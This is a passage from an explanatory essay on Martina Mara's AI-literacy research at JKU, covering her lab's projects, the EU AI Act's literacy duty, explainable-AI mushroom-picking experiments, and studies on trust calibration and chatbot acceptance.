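Mara's newer projects are for more specific groups. She is involved in a school project that uses virtual reality and stories to introduce primary and secondary pupils to AI and data, according to *KI entschlüsseln*, an entry in the project database of the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG). The project runs from July 2025 to August 2027.

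ExplAIn Together, the citizen-science project with younger and older chatbot users, examines what people already believe about how chatbots work. Psychologists call a person's idea of how something works a mental model. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up each answer in a database, for example, will expect its answers to be either correct or missing, and won't watch for invented ones. An explanation that ignores this mental model may not help much.

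JKU calls the younger participants "AI natives" and the older ones "AI immigrants." These labels could be a little misleading, because a 20-year-old who uses a chatbot all day may understand how it works no better than a 70-year-old who has tried it twice. The two groups work separately so that each can adapt the research to people its own age. Including a group aged 60 and over fills the most obvious gap in the song project, which had nobody over 62. The project is small, with a grant of €96,726 from the FWF's Top Citizen Science program. Researchers can use it to discover misconceptions nobody had thought of, but probably not to establish how common they are.

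UPLIFT_AI began in February 2026 and runs until July 2028. According to its full German title, the project studies how Upper Austrian employees perceive AI and how to improve their AI competence. JKU lists Mara as its leader, with Dimitri Prandner and Sandra Maria Siedl as co-leaders. Employees are an important group to study because they often can't choose whether to use AI. For example, a clerk whose company has built a chatbot into the accounts software has to work with it even if they dislike it.

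Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also deals with AI literacy at work. It originally required organizations to ensure that their staff had adequate AI competence. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Under the final version, in force since July 27, 2026, companies that provide or use AI systems must still take measures to support AI literacy among employees and others acting on their behalf. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

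This duty doesn't extend to most of the people Mara's songs are for. It excludes a retired woman who asks a chatbot about her medication and an applicant ranked by an AI system, because neither is an employee or acts on the company's behalf. For them, literacy still depends on schools, media and voluntary projects like the lab's. The duty does cover the employees in UPLIFT_AI, but under the new wording their employer may be able to comply by offering a course without checking whether anyone learned from it. The project would help such employers more if it tested what employees can do with AI as well as asking how competent they feel.

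## Does understanding AI change how far people trust and accept it?

In the abstract of her 2024 talk on industrial work, Mara argues that people and machines, like human colleagues, need to understand each other's goals, abilities and limits to work well together. In her view, communication before people use a system should explain why their workplace is introducing it, how it works and where its limits are, so that they form realistic expectations. While they use it, the system should indicate how reliable its results are and what it will do next. According to Mara, research from her lab shows that this kind of communication improves team performance and is closely tied to building trust.

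AI literacy belongs to the first level, since it is knowledge people bring with them. Explainable AI belongs mostly to the second.

However, "building trust" can mean that people trust a system more, that their trust is better calibrated, or that they are more willing to use the system. One of these can happen without the others. For example, someone who learns that a navigation app misjudges rush-hour traffic will trust it less during rush hour. Their trust is now better calibrated, and they will probably keep using the app.

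### Hunting mushrooms with an unreliable app

Mara's lab and JKU's Visual Data Science Lab tested AI explanations in a mushroom-picking game. In the first version, described in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), 410 people played online. They had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones, with the help of an AI app that classified photos. Some players received explanations of the app's classifications, some received a lesson on how the AI worked, some received both and the rest received neither.

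One type of explanation marked the parts of the photo that had most influenced the classification, and the other showed example pictures for comparison. The app was designed to make many mistakes and was right only 71% of the time, according to *Effects of XAI on Perception, Trust, and Acceptance*, a seminar presentation by Herold (2023) that summarizes the experiment.

Suppose a player finds a small violet mushroom and the app classifies it as an edible species. A player without explanations has only this label and perhaps a rough idea of how often the app is wrong. If the app is right seven times in ten, a player who believes every label will be wrong about three mushrooms in ten. A player with explanations can also look at the example pictures. If they show the same cap, gills and stem, the player has some reason to believe the label. If the stems look quite different, or the marked area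 is the moss around the mushroom, the player has reason to doubt it, even if the app did well on the last mushroom. Someone with calibrated trust relies on the app in the first case but not in the second.

Even when trust is well calibrated, a person still has to decide what to do. Suppose the pictures match well and the player is now 95% sure that the mushroom is edible. That confidence may be justified, but a one-in-twenty chance of poisoning is far too high for one more ingredient in a stew, so a sensible person would leave a real mushroom like this in the forest.

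Leichtmann and colleagues found that players with explanations made better decisions and had better calibrated trust. Herold adds that players without explanations reported higher trust and thought they understood the app better, and that players with higher trust did worse at classifying mushrooms. So the explanations seem to have helped partly by lowering people's trust in an app that didn't deserve much of it. This is good for calibrated trust, but it doesn't fit the idea that communication builds trust, if that means increasing it.

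### The same hunt at a festival

At the 2021 Ars Electronica Festival, the two labs turned the game into the installation AI Forest. Visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest, looking for ten model mushrooms and scanning them with a tablet. They tried to fill a digital basket with as many types as possible without including any inedible ones. The app made a recommendation, but Ars Electronica's description emphasized that the player alone decided whether to take a mushroom.

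The experiment had 328 participants in two groups. One group saw only the AI's classifications, and the other also saw both kinds of visual explanation. As in the online experiment, people who saw the explanations judged edibility better and made better decisions about what to pick. But this time the explanations had no significant effect on trust or acceptance.

The improvement in decisions is the more robust finding, since it appeared both online and among festival visitors walking around a fake forest. The result for trust is harder to interpret. With two groups of about equal size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.31 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. Festival visitors may also differ from online participants, or may answer questions about trust differently after an enjoyable game.

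Alternatively, people may have used the app more selectively without changing their overall opinion of it. For example, two players might each scan ten mushrooms, three of which the app gets wrong. The first player believes every label and gets seven right. The second uses the explanations to catch two of the errors and gets nine right. If both then rate the app's trustworthiness on a questionnaire, they may give it the same fairly good rating, because even the second player followed it eight times out of ten. The second player's trust is much better calibrated, but a single overall rating wouldn't show this.

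Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues (2023) write in their project overview, *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers*, that visual explanations can lead to more adequate trust and thereby to better decisions. The online experiment supports the claim about trust. It is less certain that more adequate trust leads to better decisions, because the festival visitors made better decisions without any clear change in the trust they reported.

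The result for acceptance casts some doubt on one of the project's starting points. *AI Forest*, the LIT Robopsychology Lab's page on the installation, describes a key challenge as people's limited acceptance of machine learning because the algorithms cannot explain their decisions understandably. If this were the main obstacle, explanations should make visitors noticeably more accepting.

A third experiment helps explain why the decisions improved. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tested three types of explanation on 501 participants. One was a heat map of the parts of the photo that influenced the AI's output, another showed the most similar example pictures, and the third named concepts the network had detected in the image. The similar pictures improved decisions the most. Heat maps, a well-established method, may be less useful to ordinary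 users than researchers had expected.

The effects also varied a lot from one mushroom to another. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or believe a correct one. So adding an explanation isn't enough, and convincing pictures next to a wrong label could make a mistake more likely.

### Does a lesson help?

The lesson in the online experiment is the closest the lab has come to testing whether AI literacy leads to better decisions. Contrary to what Leichtmann and colleagues had expected, neither the lesson nor participants' existing knowledge of AI had an effect on performance.

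A likely reason is that general knowledge doesn't help people spot particular errors. A player may know that the app learned from thousands of photos and can confuse similar species, but they can't work out from this which of the ten labels is wrong, whereas they sometimes can from the example pictures.

This is a real but limited problem for the claim that literacy helps people use AI well. The finding is about performance, so it doesn't show that the lesson left trust or acceptance unchanged. The game also gave everyone the app, so players didn't have to decide whether to use one. Literacy could matter more in that decision, because someone who understands how such apps learn might choose not to use one for real mushrooms at all.

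It is also hard to teach people much about AI in a few minutes. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) found that people's scores rose on three of four AI topics after an interactive tutorial. But once the researchers took earlier scores into account, these people did not do significantly better than those who had read a plain text version, or even those who had received no tutorial. Some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice. So the mushroom lesson may have failed to change decisions because people learned little from it.

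Other researchers have tested whether advance information helps people calibrate their trust, which is the first level of Mara's argument. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction.

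Everyone first received a general introduction that included the system's overall accuracy. One group saw no example predictions in advance. A second group saw two confident predictions, a third saw two uncertain ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group saw one of each plus a demonstration of the AI's limits, which showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a lot even though the lesion was the same.

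The examples alone made no significant difference, whether they showed confident or uncertain predictions. The demonstration of limits affected ratings of individual predictions compared with seeing no examples, but not consistently. It had no clear effect on general trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences such as how readily people already trusted AI. Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either.

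Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the advance information. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the information explained about 3%. But this difference is partly a product of how they measured calibration. They calculated the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance, mostly its performance on the cases that person saw. Different sets of cases would therefore produce different distances even if every participant gave the same ratings. Neither factor had a large influence on the trust ratings themselves, where the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the information about another 5%.

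So Mara's first level has weak support as a way to calibrate trust, at least when the information is brief and people already know the basics about the system. This experiment doesn't test her proposal that a system should indicate how reliable each result is, because every participant saw the reliability score.

### What makes people willing to use AI?

The lab has also studied acceptance separately. In *Chatbots in Banking*, Großwieser, Moradbakhti and Mara (2025) analyzed two online studies with 1,931 participants in total to find what predicts whether people intend to use a bank's AI chatbot. They tested practical factors such as usefulness, experiences such as enjoyment, and personal characteristics such as gender and openness to technology. The strongest predictors were how relevant, enjoyable and useful people found the chatbot. Ease of use, a fundamental factor in older models of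 technology acceptance, did not improve the prediction further, and neither did gender.

These are correlations with intentions, so they don't prove that making a chatbot more enjoyable would get more customers to use it. But they suggest that acceptance has little to do with calibrated trust. A customer can find a chatbot relevant and pleasant while it gives them wrong information about a mortgage. Großwieser and colleagues recommend paying more attention to the experience of talking to a chatbot. A bank could follow this advice and make its chatbot more entertaining without making wrong answers easier to spot.

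The lab has also studied AI in human resources, and Johannes Kepler University Linz lists a 2026 article by Schittko, Mara and Stiglbauer on people's attitudes and the acceptance of AI in that field. Acceptance can mean different things there. A recruiter who accepts software that ranks applicants has decided to use it, or at least benefits from it, while an applicant who accepts it is putting up with someone else's decision. If applicants learn that such software can repeat past discrimination, they may accept it less, which would be a reasonable response to becoming more AI literate.

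### People who know less may want AI more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports four polls in which between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI want to use it more. The researchers also asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all of them chose customers with higher AI literacy.

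The seven studies in the paper found that people who know less about AI are usually more receptive to it, meaning more inclined to use it, which is close to acceptance. In six of the studies, the researchers measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test, whereas Mara's song experiment relied on self-ratings. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. Students with lower scores were more inclined to use it. The effect was modest, since seven more correct answers went with a drop of about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

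Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. If someone believes that writing a love poem requires feelings, a machine that writes one astonishes them, and this awe makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that the machine relies on patterns in text is less impressed. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found that seeing AI as magical and feeling awe at it statistically accounted for part of the link.

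The last study tested the explanation by changing the tasks. Some of its 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to require human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial. Others considered tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. Participants who got six more answers right on a 17-question test tended to rate their preference for AI about 0.7 points lower on a seven-point scale for the first kind of task, and about 0.5 points higher for the second. So people who know more about AI aren't against it in general.

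This is a challenge for Mara, whose 2024 talk had a subtitle about the need to demystify how we talk about AI. Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may make it less appealing. They also suggest that marketers could win over people with low AI literacy by promoting an "aura of magic" and emphasizing how AI emulates human traits. That is nearly the opposite of what Mara recommends, and it gives companies a commercial reason to keep making chatbots seem human. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni said the research was "purely descriptive" and not a call to prey on people who know less.

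Another finding fits Mara's view that some fears come from misunderstanding. People with higher AI literacy were less afraid of AI's impact on humanity and thought it was more capable, even though they were apparently less keen to use it.

None of this shows what would happen if Mara taught people about AI. Tully and colleagues measured how much people already knew, and people who have studied AI may differ from others in ways that also affect how much they want to use it. The researchers tried to rule out some of these differences, including general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology, but they say future studies should test the effects of literacy programs.

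### Is the aim acceptance or good judgment?

If Mara wants people to judge AI soundly, lower acceptance isn't necessarily a failure. A student who understands chatbots and decides to write their own essay may learn more. A patient who stops asking a chatbot about drug interactions may be safer. On this view, a literacy project should make people more willing to use AI where it works well and less willing where it doesn't.

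This is a good reply, but the results from Tully and colleagues don't show that people with higher literacy judge better. These people distinguish between tasks by whether they seem to require human traits, which is not the same as whether AI does them well. AI may write a good editorial without having any opinions. Someone who refuses its help because it has no feelings could be mistaken, as could someone who uses it because it seems magical.

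The reply also means that Mara can't count greater trust or enthusiasm as evidence of success. If either more or less trust can be an improvement, researchers have to compare people's trust with how well the system performs. Researchers could do this in the mushroom experiments because they knew which mushrooms were edible. It is much harder with a general chatbot, whose reliability varies from one question to the next.

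Mara has often, though not consistently, taken this line, most clearly in her 2022 criticism of designing for acceptance. The lab's page on AI Forest presented limited acceptance as a key problem, while the experiments examined whether people's trust was appropriate. The banking study was again about what makes people willing to use a chatbot. This is a reasonable thing to study, and knowing what attracts people could even help protect them, but the study's design advice is about making chatbots better to interact with rather than easier to judge.

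The 2024 abstract contains both ideas. Mara wants people to form "adequate" expectations of AI, which could mean expecting less of it. But she writes only of building trust, without saying that trust should be adequate too. The two aims are compatible when factory workers wrongly distrust a reliable robot, but they conflict when the robot is unreliable. A manager who wants the new machine to succeed could then use the abstract to justify a briefing meant mainly to stop workers from objecting.
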